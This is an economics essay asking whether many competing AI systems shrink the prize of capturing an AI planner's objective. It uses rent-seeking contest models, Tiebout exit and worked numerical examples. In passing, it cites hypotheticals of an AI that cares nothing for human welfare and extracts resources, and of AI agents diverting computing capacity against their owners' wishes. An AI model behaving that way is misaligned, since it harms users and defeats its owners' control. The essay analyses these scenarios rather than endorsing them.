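# Whether competing AI systems make capture less valuable than a single AI planner

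## The argument that competition shrinks the prize

Economists often reason about a planner, an imaginary authority that allocates a whole society's resources. One AI system could in principle fill that role by setting taxes, rationing medical care and directing investment for an entire population. Here, a *planner* means a single AI system whose decisions allocate resources or set rules for a whole population. Its *objective* is what its makers built and instructed it to pursue, including its values and defaults. A *captor* is a person or group, such as an owner, an official or a lobby, that gains influence over the objective. The *prize* is the total value to captors of steering the objective, or of steering all the objectives if there are several systems.

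Public choice, the branch of economics that studies voters, politicians and officials as people who respond to incentives, suggests that control of a single AI planner would be an enormous prize and that people would waste a great deal fighting over it. It also suggests that the remedy is to have many competing systems and leave people free to quit a bad one. This reasoning draws on the idea of rent-seeking and does not assume that whoever plans for everybody is benevolent.

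### Rent and rent-seeking

A rent, in the sense that goes back to David Ricardo, is a payment for a resource beyond what is needed to keep it in its present use. David Henderson, writing for the online economics library Econlib, gives the example of someone who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for anything over $130,000, and so collects $20,000 in rent. There is nothing wrong with collecting such a rent. Economists use "rent-seeking" to mean spending resources to win a rent instead of producing something, typically by lobbying a government for a subsidy, a tariff or a rule that hampers competitors. Henderson thinks "privilege seeking" would be a better name.

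The idea came from a puzzle in the American economist Gordon Tullock's 1967 paper *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, which opens by observing that measured losses from monopolies and tariffs were consistently tiny. Two estimates for the United States put the loss from monopoly at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. The calculations treated a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers to owners, with no loss to society as a whole. Tullock asked how much the owners had spent to get that profit.

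Suppose a firm earns almost no profit but could earn $100 if its rivals disappeared. If $99 is enough to force them out, the firm will spend it. Tullock (2003) explains in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* that proper accounts would then show a profit of $1, because the other $99 went on securing the privilege, and a researcher looking for the damage done by monopoly would find almost none. Theft similarly uses up real resources through the thief's effort and the victim's precautions, even though the stolen goods merely change hands.

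Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent seeking" in 1974 in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which described how people competed for import licences in countries that required them. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they did not need. Elsewhere, firms moved to the capital or hired officials' relatives. Some people earned degrees and then stayed unemployed while they waited for a government post with good unofficial income. Krueger noted that most of these people did not think of themselves as rent seekers.

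Her model makes the cost exact. A quota fixes the quantity of imports, M, and distributors earn a margin p on each unit. Let w be the wage in farming, D the number of workers that distributing the imports requires, and S the number of people who chase licences and produce nothing. People leave farming for the licence trade until the average return there has fallen to the farm wage:

w = pM / (D + S)

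The total rent is what distributors earn above ordinary wages, pM − wD. By the equation, this equals wS, the wages that the seekers would have earned on farms. Suppose the margins total 1,000, the farm wage is 10, and 60 workers can do the distributing. Their ordinary wages would be 600, which leaves a rent of 400. Forty more people therefore compete for the rent, and the farm work they give up is worth 400, as much as the whole rent.

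Krueger estimated rents at 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15 percent of gross national product in Turkey in 1968. These figures measure the rents available, which equal the waste only if competition was as fierce as the model assumes. Henderson points out that Krueger did not estimate how much of the rent people actually wasted in competing for it. Tullock later held, tentatively, that spending on rent-seeking in democracies was not very large. Contest models examine how closely spending tracks the value at stake. In these models, each bidder's chance of winning rises with its own spending, and every bidder loses what it spends.

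### The benevolent planner assumption

Public choice developed in opposition to the kind of argument that says these problems concern only corrupt or clumsy governments, and that a well-designed AI planner would refuse to hand out privileges. The foreword to an Econlib edition of *The Power to Tax*, by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, identifies two assumptions in the older economics of taxation, that policymakers face no political constraints (they are despots) and that they want only to do good (they are benevolent). Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, credited the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell with the advice to drop this picture, in remarks reprinted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2003).

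*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) still makes this assumption. It starts from online platforms that pursue profit and adds a social planner as a third party that aligns them with society's preferences. This is a reasonable way to define a good outcome, but it leaves open who the planner is and who influences the planner.

Buchanan's doubt did not depend on rulers being wicked. Buchanan (2003), in *Politics Without Romance*, grants that people in political roles may act partly for what they believe is the general interest. In his Nobel lecture, excerpted by Cafe Hayek (2017), he assumed only that self-interest has some influence on people's choices, not that it dominates them. An essay of his in Econlib's *The Threat of Leviathan* urges reformers to stop searching for evil men and look at institutions run by ordinary people. In his account of rent-seeking, people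 will invest resources to capture any value available through politics, and what the losers invest is wasted.

Interest groups could spend money to influence an AI planner at many points. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) examines AI systems that optimise tax policy. Policymakers would have to choose the system's goal function (the quantity it maximises), the variables it may change, such as rates, exemptions and credits, and the data it may use. An industry could influence these choices without tampering with the software, by arguing, with evidence and in good faith, that its exemption should stay off the list of variables or that the goal should include a measure on which it does well. The study also notes that systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward signal) give no weight to anything outside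 the goal function or its explicit constraints. A group missing from the goal therefore has a strong reason to spend money on getting in, and everyone else has a reason to spend on staying in, much like the potential victims in Tullock's account of theft.

The designers' good intentions help less than they might seem to, because the designers need information that interested parties hold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this point to a central AI regulator, whose rules firms would subtly shape even without corruption. Somebody must also revise the objective when circumstances change, and that person becomes the next target for capture. Locking the objective permanently would remove these later targets but raise the stakes of the initial fight over it.

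The size of the prize depends on how much the planner decides. Buchanan claimed in 1980 that rent-seeking is "directly related to the scope and range of governmental activity" (quoted in DBx 2020, *Quotation of the Day*, on the Cafe Hayek blog). Capturing a planner that sets bus timetables is worth little. Krueger imagined the opposite extreme, a system of restrictions so complete that rent-seeking would be the only route to gain and entrepreneurs would do nothing else. She did not think such an economy could exist. A single AI system that allocated everything would come closer to it than import licensing ever did.

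### The argument in four premises

The closest published version of the competing-systems argument is by Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Henry Thompson imagines an AI system that cares nothing for human welfare and is too strong for humans to punish. It has rivals, though, and humans can move between them. If it takes everything, people flee and its future income collapses, so it takes less. The reasoning resembles Charles Tiebout's 1956 account of local governments that compete for residents. In Thompson's model the machine itself does the taking, but a human captor who steers a machine faces the same incentive, and must in addition spend something to get hold of the controls. Put in those terms, the argument has four premises:

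1. Capturing a system pays because the people under it cannot leave, so a captor can take a great deal without losing them.
2. Where there are rival systems with separately set objectives, people can leave one that a captor steers against them.
3. Each captor can therefore take less, roughly as much per person as it would cost that person to leave.
4. People spend on capture according to what it yields, so they spend less on it.

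In premise 3, the cost of leaving is the switching cost plus any quality a user gives up by moving to the next best system.

Competition shrinks the total prize because users can leave, so ease of switching matters more than the number of systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner governs 10 million people and its captor can take $100 from each, for a prize of $1 billion. If the population is split evenly among ten systems and users cannot switch, each captor takes $100 million and the total is still $1 billion. If users can switch at a cost of $15, each captor gets at most $15 million and the total falls to at most $150 million. With the same switching cost, two systems would reduce the total just as much, while fifty systems without switching would leave it at $1 billion.

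Some premises are safer than others. Thompson's own paper gives a reason to doubt premise 1. A ruler who expects to hold a trapped population for a long time has a stake in its output, which economists call an encompassing interest, and so has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing. A lone captor might therefore take less than premise 1 suggests.

That possibility also threatens premise 3. If several controllers can each take from the same people, none of them bears the full damage, and together they may take more than one would. It is hard to say in general whether they would. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to work that the owners did not want. In the model, market prices only partly restrain the diversion, and putting more firms' agents under one controller can either raise or reduce it.

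Premise 2 can be challenged on the facts. If only a few firms have frontier systems, users may have no good alternative to switch to. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes a market in which a handful of firms increasingly control the chips and data, and business customers complain of high switching costs. The complaints are anecdotal, but the argument depends on those costs being low. Systems that look separate may also share an owner, supplier or regulator, in which case a captor needs to capture only that one party.

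One objection to premise 4 is that spending depends on how people compete as well as on what they compete for. People could spend more in total on ten small contests than on one large one.

The objection about races is consistent with all four premises. Competing developers may hurry, neglect safety and fail to coordinate when coordination matters most. People could therefore end up worse off even if competition does shrink the prize.

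### Four things called plurality

*Plurality* here means several AI systems that have separately set objectives and that people can choose among. Writers use the word, or near equivalents, for at least four arrangements, some of which meet only one of those two conditions.

Several independent firms each train a model and set its objective, and users choose among the models. The four premises apply most directly to this arrangement.

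One developer may sell a dozen models, or let other companies adapt one model and compete to sell the results. Users get a choice, but anyone who influences the original developer may influence every version at once. The owner of the original model can also end the arrangement. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes this point about a centralised project that licenses its models out: the competition would be a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse than competition that firms must engage in to survive.

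An American AI system and a Chinese one may have separate objectives, but most residents of either country cannot easily move to the other, so each government could still have captive users at home. Rivalry between the states may limit what someone who captures one system can do abroad, but that is a different benefit from protecting users at home.

In one arrangement, each user has a personal AI agent that is loyal to them. *The Market Singularity*, a forum essay, proposes making AIs as loyal as possible to their owners or operators and using competition to limit what the AIs themselves can extract. In theory, this arrangement divides control most finely. But a million personal agents might all run on one company's model, and whoever shaped that model's defaults would have some influence over all of them.

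The current dispute is mostly about the number of developers. Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively concludes that merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as humans at any task) into one project would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. Those who favour a single project argue that it would reduce racing between developers and better protect the models from theft.

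### Commercial rent and control rent

Control of an AI system can yield two kinds of income. The *commercial rent* is the profit from selling a model beyond what the developer needs to stay in business. The *control rent*, which is the prize in this argument, is the value of steering what the model does, for instance by tilting its shopping advice towards a sponsor, its tax plan towards an industry or its news summaries towards a party.

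Commercial rent and control rent can go to different people. A developer's shareholders collect the commercial rent, while an official who leans on the developer can enjoy control rent without owning a share. Pursuing the two also has different effects on everyone else. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) describes rent-seeking as the process that turns transfers into social costs, because people use up real resources to capture them. If a developer spends a billion dollars improving its model to win customers, the result is a better model, whereas a billion dollars spent lobbying over a planner's objective mostly moves advantages from one group to another.

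Competition also affects the two rents differently. Users can compare prices, so rival sellers can push the commercial rent down quickly. Steering is much harder to see, and users who do not notice it have no reason to leave. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI?* raises a related worry about the rents that AI agents might keep for themselves, which grow as the agents become harder to monitor, although competition between agents can limit them. A market could therefore have low prices and thin profits while the control rent stayed large. Thin profits might even make steering more likely, since a developer that earns little from its users has more reason to sell influence over them and less to lose if they find out.

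## How spending on influence follows the value of the prize

The case for competing systems depends on people spending less on capture when there is less to win. Economists' standard model for examining this, which Tullock introduced in 1980, treats the contest as a lottery. Each dollar spent on influence buys one ticket, so a bidder who holds a quarter of the tickets has a one-in-four chance of winning the prize. Bidders don't get their money back, whether they win or lose.

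### Tullock's contest

Let n identical bidders compete for a prize worth V. If one of them spends x and the others together spend Y, that bidder can expect to gain

V · x / (x + Y) − x

One more dollar raises the bidder's expected winnings by V·Y / (x + Y)². The bidder keeps spending as long as this is more than a dollar, and stops where it equals one. Because the bidders are identical, they all spend the same amount in equilibrium (a set of outlays that no bidder would want to change alone), so Y = (n − 1)x. Putting that into the stopping condition gives:

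- outlay of each bidder: V(n − 1)/n²
- total outlay: V(n − 1)/n
- expected profit of each bidder: V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n²

In equilibrium, two bidders together spend half the value of the prize, four spend three quarters and ten spend nine tenths. Corchón's *The theory of contests* proves that this equilibrium is the only one. Each extra bidder makes the others spend a little less but raises the total. The bidders would all do better if they agreed to spend nothing and drew lots, since each would have the same chance of winning.

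### Dividing a prize does not shrink it

Suppose four bidders want control of a planner with 100 million users, and steering its objective is worth $10 billion a year, or $100 per user. By the formulas, each bidder spends $1.875 billion a year, for a total of $7.5 billion, and can expect a profit of $625 million.

If four systems of 25 million users each replace the planner, steering any one of them is worth $2.5 billion. The same four bidders compete for every system, and each spends about $469 million on each one, so together they spend $1.875 billion per system. Total spending is still $7.5 billion, because bidders spend a fixed fraction of the value at stake, however it is divided. Spending falls only if the total value falls. If users' option to leave halved that value to $5 billion, the same bidders would spend $3.75 billion.

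Dividing the planner does make it less likely that one bidder ends up controlling everything. That was certain with a single planner, but with four separate lotteries the chance is 1 in 64. Anyone worried about concentrated power would count that as a large improvement, even though the bidders waste as much money as before.

The example also assumes that a quarter of the users is worth a quarter of the prize. That may be wrong for a captor who wants to swing a national election through news summaries and gains nothing from influencing only a few voters. Such a captor needs to win several systems, so the contest resembles a series of battles. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that two rivals in such a contest always spend less than the prize on average. But the upper limit on their spending approaches the full prize as the number of battles needed for victory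 grows, so needing to win more systems does not guarantee low waste.

### The cost of entering

So far bidders have paid only for influence itself. In practice they must first learn how a system works, hire people who understand it and get to know whoever sets its objective, all of which adds a fixed cost F. A bidder in a contest with n participants earns V/n² before paying F, so the nth bidder enters only if V/n² is greater than F.

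Suppose F is $50 million for each system and there are only four bidders. The table shows what happens as the same $10 billion is divided among more systems.

| Number of systems | Value of each | Bidders who enter each | Total spent on influence | Total spent on entry | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10 billion | 4 | $7.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 4 | $2.5 billion | 4 | $7.5 billion | $0.8 billion | $8.3 billion |
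| 10 | $1 billion | 4 | $7.5 billion | $2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 40 | $250 million | 2 | $5 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| 100 | $100 million | 1 | almost nothing | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 250 | $40 million | 0 | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Splitting control among a moderate number of systems increases the waste, because bidders pay to enter every contest. They spend $1.8 billion more on ten systems than on a single planner. With 250 systems, none is worth the entry cost, so nobody tries to capture any of them, even though users cannot leave. This is an exception to the rule that division does not help, but it depends on bidders paying the entry cost F again for each system. A lobby that has learned to influence one AI developer could probably use the same staff and methods on the next.

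In the row with 100 systems, one bidder enters each contest, faces no opposition and takes control for little more than $50 million. Total spending is lower than with a single planner, but captors control every system and can take just as much from users.

The limit of four interested bidders also matters. Richard Posner argued in 1975 that bidders together spend as much as the prize is worth. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* traces his claim to an assumption of free entry, under which any remaining profit attracts new bidders until no profit is left. In the example, free entry would bring fourteen bidders to the single planner, and they would spend almost the entire $10 billion on influence and entry costs.

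Krueger's farm workers entered the licence trade in much the same way. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* reports that Corcoran applied the idea to Tullock's contest in 1984. In Corchón's version, more people join when the prize is larger, and fewer join when ordinary work pays better.

### Unequal bidders

Bidders rarely have equal stakes or equal access. Suppose one industry values control of the planner at $10 billion a year and another values it at $2.5 billion. In Corchón's version of the model, each bidder spends in proportion to its stake, and the two together spend V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂), where V₁ and V₂ are their stakes. Here that total is $2 billion. The industry with the larger stake spends $1.6 billion and wins 80 percent of the time. Two industries that each valued control at $10 billion would together spend $5 billion.

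By the same formula, a third industry would join only if control were worth more to it than the $2 billion that the other two already spend. The favourite's expected profit is $6.4 billion, compared with $5 billion if a free coin toss decided the winner. Corchón shows that with two bidders, the favourite does better than it would in a coin toss when its stake is more than about 2.4 times its rival's.

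Being able to gain influence easily has the same effect as having a large stake. The owner of an AI company, who can have an AI system's objective changed by giving an instruction, has a very large advantage over an outside lobby. The model implies that outsiders would then spend little because they would expect to lose, so low spending would be a sign that someone already held the prize.

### What an extra dollar buys

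In the basic lottery, each dollar buys one ticket, so doubling everyone's spending leaves everyone's chances the same. But once a lobby's experts have made their case to whoever sets an objective, further reports and dinners may add little. Economists represent this with an exponent, r, so that a bidder who spends x holds xʳ tickets. When r is below one, additional spending brings diminishing returns, and total spending becomes r(n − 1)V/n. With r at one half, the four bidders in the example would spend $3.75 billion in total. They would spend the same amount across four separate systems, because the total is still a fixed share of V.

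An exponent above one means that a small lead in spending brings a larger lead in the chance of winning, as it might if a committee nearly always adopted the best-funded proposal. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives r = n/(n − 1) as the exponent at which the expected profit of n bidders falls to zero, which is 2 for two bidders and 4/3 for four. Later work found that, above that exponent, bidders together spend the full value of the prize on average. Tullock had concluded that they would spend more, but a bidder who expected to lose money could stay out.

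Division reduces spending in some other contests. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) examines a case with many bidders in which doubling one's effort quadruples its cost. The share of the prize that bidders spend then rises in proportion to the prize, and if the prize is large enough they spend more than it is worth. If influence worked this way, dividing one prize into four would cut total spending to a quarter, because bidders would make a quarter of the effort in each contest, at a sixteenth of the cost. This result holds only if the cost of effort starts from zero in each contest, and there is little evidence on whether it does for lobbying.

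Timing can raise spending. In Tullock's contest everybody bids at once, but lobbyists can often see what their rivals have already done. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when bidders move one after another, even a few of them together spend almost the full value of the prize. With two bidders, the order makes no difference to the outcome.

### Many targets with weak defences

In the contests above, some bidder always gains control. Auditors, journalists and the developer's own security staff may prevent that. If their spending, D, counts as tickets for leaving the objective alone, and a single captor bids against them, then by the same reasoning as before the captor does best by spending √(VD) − D.

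If watchdogs spend $2.5 billion protecting the $10 billion planner, the captor also spends $2.5 billion and succeeds half the time, so it controls $5 billion of value on average. Splitting the planner into four doesn't change these totals as long as the watchdogs spend $625 million on each system.

Small systems might get much less protection than that. A small developer may have little or no security staff, and a newspaper that would assign five reporters to a national planner may assign none to the fourth-largest chatbot. Suppose that each of the four systems gets $100 million of protection. The captor then spends $400 million on each one and succeeds 80 percent of the time. The captor's total spending falls from $2.5 billion to $1.6 billion, but the value under the captor's control rises from $5 billion to $8 billion on average. A drop in spending on influence therefore doesn't show that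 the reform has reduced capture.

Watchdogs might also become more efficient. If auditing software, for example, let them copy the full $2.5 billion defence to every system at no extra cost, the captor would not bid. Whether division makes capture easier therefore depends a good deal on whether one defence can protect many systems.

Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reviews laboratory studies of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their budgets among several targets. As the theory predicts, players with large budgets spend something on every target, while players with small budgets spend nothing on some of them. An underfunded regulator facing a well-funded lobby would probably also leave some targets unprotected.

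### What people do in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely observe what real bidders spend, how able they are or how much luck is involved, so they have tested the theory by paying volunteers to compete. Millner and Pratt ran the first such experiment on Tullock's lottery in 1989. They put people into pairs, reshuffled the pairs each round and offered a prize of $8. The formula predicts that each person will bid $2, but the average bid was significantly higher, and individual bids varied widely.

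Later experiments mostly found the same thing. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) compares 30 of them and finds significant overbidding in 28. Bids in the median experiment were 72 percent above the prediction, and overbidding in the 28 ranged from 10 to 256 percent. In several experiments, the average participant lost money.

The gap between actual and predicted spending grows with the number of competitors. Lim and colleagues found that bids exceeded the prediction by 30 percent with two bidders, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. The formula predicts that nine bidders will together spend 89 percent of the prize's value, so they spent nearly three times what it was worth. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalyzed the pooled data from the 30 experiments, in which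 overbidding also rises with the number of contestants.

Some of this overbidding is probably error. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120 tokens, for which the predicted bid is 22.5. Participants bid 29.3 on average when he gave them 60 tokens to bid with, and 21.0 when he gave them 40. This fits error because people who choose partly at random will bid more when they have more to bid. But having more money may also make people more willing to spend it.

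Some people also seem to like winning. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, participants played thirty rounds for a prize of 120 and then bid for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent still bid, though they knew they would have to pay their bids and would receive nothing. Those who bid more for the prize of zero also tended to bid more for the real prize. If lobbyists and politicians share this taste, spending on capture would not fall to zero as the prize shrank, and splitting a single AI planner into competing systems would give them more contests to enjoy winning.

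Applying these percentages to the running example would be a mistake. Overbidding of 72 percent would have the four bidders spend $12.9 billion a year to win $10 billion, and companies would presumably notice the loss. Volunteers in the experiments play for small sums that the experimenter has usually just given them.

The direction of the effects is more useful than their size. Sheremeta concluded in a 2018 review that most of the theory's predictions about how effort changes hold up despite the overbidding: total effort rises with the prize, does not fall as more bidders join, and drops when bidders are unequal. Experiments therefore support the claim that a smaller prize attracts less spending, although nobody has tested it on prizes worth billions.

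### Why is there so little money in politics?

Outside the laboratory, spending on influence often looks too small for the prize. Around 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given the value of the policies at stake and the influence that campaign contributions supposedly bought. If four equal bidders together spend three quarters of the prize, contributions should total about $750 million for every billion dollars of favours the government hands out.

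Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, argue that campaign contributions buy little. Only one in four of the studies they reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. After controlling for differences among legislators and among their constituents, they found little relationship between money and votes. They concluded that the real question was why organised interests give at all. Their evidence concerns campaign contributions, but Krueger's licence seekers used other channels, such as hiring officials' relatives. A full count of influence spending would also include those channels, lobbyists' salaries and sponsored research.

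If money buys little influence, the exponent r is close to zero. With r at 0.01, the four bidders in the example would spend $75 million a year in total on a $10 billion prize. With so little spent, competition between AI systems would prevent very little waste. It could still affect users, since someone may gain control of a system by owning it or by being appointed to run it.

Free-riding is another possible explanation. When an industry association wins a favourable rule, all its member firms benefit, whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose that each of the four bidders is an association of 25 equal firms that would share the $10 billion if their association won. A firm deciding whether to spend another dollar considers only its own share, $400 million. In Corchón's model of groups with constant costs, each association then spends as if the prize were worth $400 million, and total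 spending falls from $7.5 billion to $300 million.

Experiments give limited support to the idea that free riding within groups keeps spending low. Sheremeta's 2018 review finds even more overbidding in contests between groups than between individuals, and almost all the studies of group size find that larger groups are more likely to win. But members of a laboratory team may feel more loyalty to one another than rival firms in a trade association do. A captor who acts alone, such as a company's controlling shareholder, would not have a free-rider problem.

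Tullock pointed to free-riding and political accountability. In a co-written paper, the economist Arye Hillman affirms both explanations and argues that they can help locate rent seekers under different political institutions. Accountability makes the prize smaller than the government's budget would suggest, because a politician who grants too many favours may lose the next election.

Voters would still place some restraint on an elected government that ran a planner, to the extent that they could find out what the planner's objective contained. A private company that ran a planner would face no election. If its users could not leave either, one of the main reasons Tullock gave for low spending in democracies would not apply, and past political spending would be a poor guide to how much people would pay to control the planner.

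## How the option to leave limits what a captor can take

So far, this report has assumed that steering an AI planner with 100 million users is worth $10 billion a year. A captor who steers harder earns more from each user until users give up on the system, and that point determines how much capture is worth. Economists worked out most of this reasoning while studying towns and taxes.

### Moving house as a market test

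Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had argued that no market can show how much people want a public good such as national defence. Everybody enjoys it at once, so a shrewd taxpayer will understate the wish for it and let others pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that people can reveal which local services they want by choosing where to live, much as they reveal what they want by buying things in a shop. A family that wants good schools can move to a town that has them, and a golfer can pick a town with a municipal course. Each town government in this model offers a fixed package of taxes and services without trying to please anyone, and the packages that suit enough people survive.

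The model depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so that no job ties them down. It also assumes that no town's actions help or harm its neighbours, and that each town has a best size, such as the 13,000 residents who can fit on its beach, and recruits or sheds people to reach it.

Tiebout then relaxed the assumption that moving costs nothing. If lifeguards across the country win higher wages, taxes rise in every town with a beach. A resident who never swims could save by living in a town without one, but will put up with any tax increase smaller than the cost of moving. Similarly, a chatbot user whose assistant has begun to favour a sponsor will put up with the bias if it harms them less than switching would.

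Theorists have since disputed how widely Tiebout's result applies. *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (Bewley 1981) proves a rigorous version, but only under special assumptions that make local public goods essentially private, and gives examples where the result fails without them. *Multijurisdictional economies, the Tiebout Hypothesis, and sorting* (Wooders 1999) is more favourable, and finds support in cooperative game theory for a near-optimal outcome when small groups are effective. How well the result applies to AI depends largely on the service. Tiebout's reasoning fits a personal writing assistant better than it fits towns, because the assistant is already a private good and its user can replace it without moving house. Bewley's doubts apply in full to an AI system that sets taxes or plans flood defences, because it serves a whole population.

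People can respond to bad treatment by leaving or by staying and complaining, which Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He worried that easy exit weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, leave first. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had switched to road transport. Hirschman also pointed out that when several firms are equally poor, unhappy customers may just switch from one to another, so that no firm loses enough business to notice.

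Both worries apply to AI. The users best able to detect that someone has captured a system can probably also replace it most easily. Once they leave, the remaining users are less likely to learn of the capture.

### A government that takes all it can

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Brennan and Buchanan applied Tiebout's argument to greedy rulers. They model government as a Leviathan that maximizes its surplus, which is its revenue R minus the amount G it has to spend on public services. If services take a fixed share a of revenue, the surplus is (1 − a)R, so the ruler raises as much revenue as possible. A captor is in much the same position, since the system has to stay good enough to use and the captor keeps whatever steering it provides beyond that.

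In the limiting case, moving costs nothing, nobody prefers one place to another, and nobody earns more by living in a particular place. Any government that taxes for its own benefit then loses all its residents at once. Free movement therefore restrains taxes as a constitutional limit would, and the surplus is zero however greedy the rulers are.

The option to leave no longer fully protects people once they have reasons to stay. A government can exploit someone who likes living in its territory, and a government with sunny beaches or oil can take more than one with neither. Brennan and Buchanan call this advantage a locational rent. An AI system that is much better than its rivals gives users the same kind of reason to stay, so whoever captures the best system can bias it the most before users leave.

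When there are many governments close together, residents don't have to move as far to leave, and the governments find it harder to agree to keep taxes up. But small governments cost more to run, and some services benefit people far beyond the border. Residents also can't count on being free to move unless a constitution guarantees it. An AI developer can likewise make it harder for users to take their data elsewhere.

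Exit can also eliminate useful services. Suppose a service benefits the whole country whichever region pays for it. Any region that taxes its residents to provide the service loses them all to regions that don't, and the country ends up with no tax and no service. Brennan and Buchanan accept this loss, and hold that nobody can tell in advance whether it is larger or smaller than the waste under a single greedy government.

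### From $10 billion to $4 billion

In the running example, let d be the bias a captor builds into a system, measured by how far it tilts advice, rankings or decisions away from what serves the user. The captor earns $10 a year from each user for every unit of bias, and the user loses d²/2 dollars a year. Because the loss grows with the square of the bias, a user loses very little when an assistant picks a sponsor's kettle that is almost as good as the best one, but much more when the bias is strong. Users leave once their loss exceeds the cost of leaving, c. The captor therefore raises the bias until d²/2 = c, which gives d = √(2c) and earnings of 10√(2c) dollars a year per user.

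With a single AI planner, a user who leaves has to do without AI, which costs them $50 a year. The captor can set d at 10 and earn $100 from each of 100 million users, for a total prize of $10 billion. Suppose rival systems reduce the cost of leaving to $8, perhaps $5 for the trouble of moving and $3 because the next best system is slightly worse. The captor can then set d no higher than 4, and steering all the systems together is worth $4 billion. By Tullock's formula, four equal bidders spend three quarters of the prize in total, so their spending falls from $7.5 billion to $3 billion.

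| Cost of leaving | Bias | Prize over all systems | Users' total loss | Spending by four bidders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 (no rival) | 10 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $8 | 4 | $4 billion | $0.8 billion | $3 billion |
| $2 | 2 | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $0.50 | 1 | $1 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.75 billion |

The prize falls more slowly than the cost of leaving. Cutting that cost from $50 to $8, an 84 percent drop, shrinks the prize by only 60 percent, and halving the prize again requires cutting the cost to $2. Users' losses fall faster than the prize, in proportion to the cost of leaving. These proportions follow from the assumption that users' losses rise with the square of the bias. If losses rose in proportion to bias, the prize would fall as fast as the cost of leaving.

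The example also departs from the rule of thumb that a captor can take about as much per person as it would cost that person to leave. The rule holds when the captor takes money directly from users, but a captor who sells influence can earn more than the user loses. At a bias of 4, sponsors pay $40 to influence someone who is only $8 worse off, presumably because the sponsors win sales from their competitors.

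The $4 billion figure assumes that users can always move to a system nobody has captured. If captors instead hold all four systems and each sets its bias at 4, a user who moves pays the $8 and still loses $8 a year to the new system's bias. Any one captor could then raise its bias to about 5.7 without losing users, and the others could go higher. Competition for users limits this increase. If all four systems had a bias of 10, a captor who lowered its bias to 9 would make moving worthwhile for the other captors' users, who would gain $9.50 from the lower bias. That captor could go from earning $2.5 billion on a quarter of the users to $9 billion on all of them. In this version the prize never settles and varies between about $4 billion and $10 billion. One uncaptured rival that users can move to cheaply may reduce the prize more than several captured ones.

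### What stays behind when people leave

In a 1981 paper subtitled "Does Tiebout Need Politics?", Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz concluded that competition among towns is not enough to restrain local governments, because residents who leave can't take their land with them. When a town overtaxes houses, their value falls, so owners bear the loss even if they sell and leave. Having more towns limits what each government can take, but each can still take some of the income from land.

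Later theory supports the same conclusion. Epple and Nechyba, in *Fiscal Decentralization*, review models in which competition works perfectly and find that they depend on treating land as a good that can pass freely between towns. With fixed borders, competition works perfectly only if new towns or new land can appear without limit wherever demand rises, which they consider implausible. Evidence that good schools and low taxes push up house prices therefore supports Tiebout's claim that people choose among towns, but it also indicates that there are too few of the towns they want.

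Calabrese, Epple and Romano found that when towns raise money through property taxes, central provision is often more efficient than provision by many competing towns. Poorer households move to richer towns, buy little housing there and so pay little tax for the services. This is a reason to doubt that competition produces the best result for everyone, but it doesn't bear directly on how much a captor can take. That depends on what people would have to give up by leaving. For an AI user, that might be years of conversation history, custom tools or the habits of an entire office.

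### Decentralisation and corruption across countries

If the option to leave restrains rulers, countries whose government is split into many local units should have less corruption. Researchers have tested this and found conflicting results.

In *Decentralization and Corruption* (2002), Fisman and Gatti found that, across 57 countries, those with more local spending had less corruption, after allowing for income, civil liberties and population. They measured decentralisation by state and local governments' share of government spending between 1980 and 1995, and corruption by a widely used index of how likely officials are to demand bribes. Where the local share was one standard deviation higher, about 14 percentage points, corruption was 40 percent of a standard deviation lower. A second index gave similar results for 29 countries. With a third, based on German exporters' accounts of kickbacks,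 the link was weaker, and whether it appeared depended on which other factors Fisman and Gatti included.

Causation may run the other way, since corrupt officials in a capital have a reason to keep public spending centralised. Fisman and Gatti tried to address this by using the origin of each country's legal system to predict how decentralised the country would be, and the estimated effect of decentralisation grew by about two thirds. This method is valid only if legal origin affects corruption solely through decentralisation, and they discuss research that casts doubt on this.

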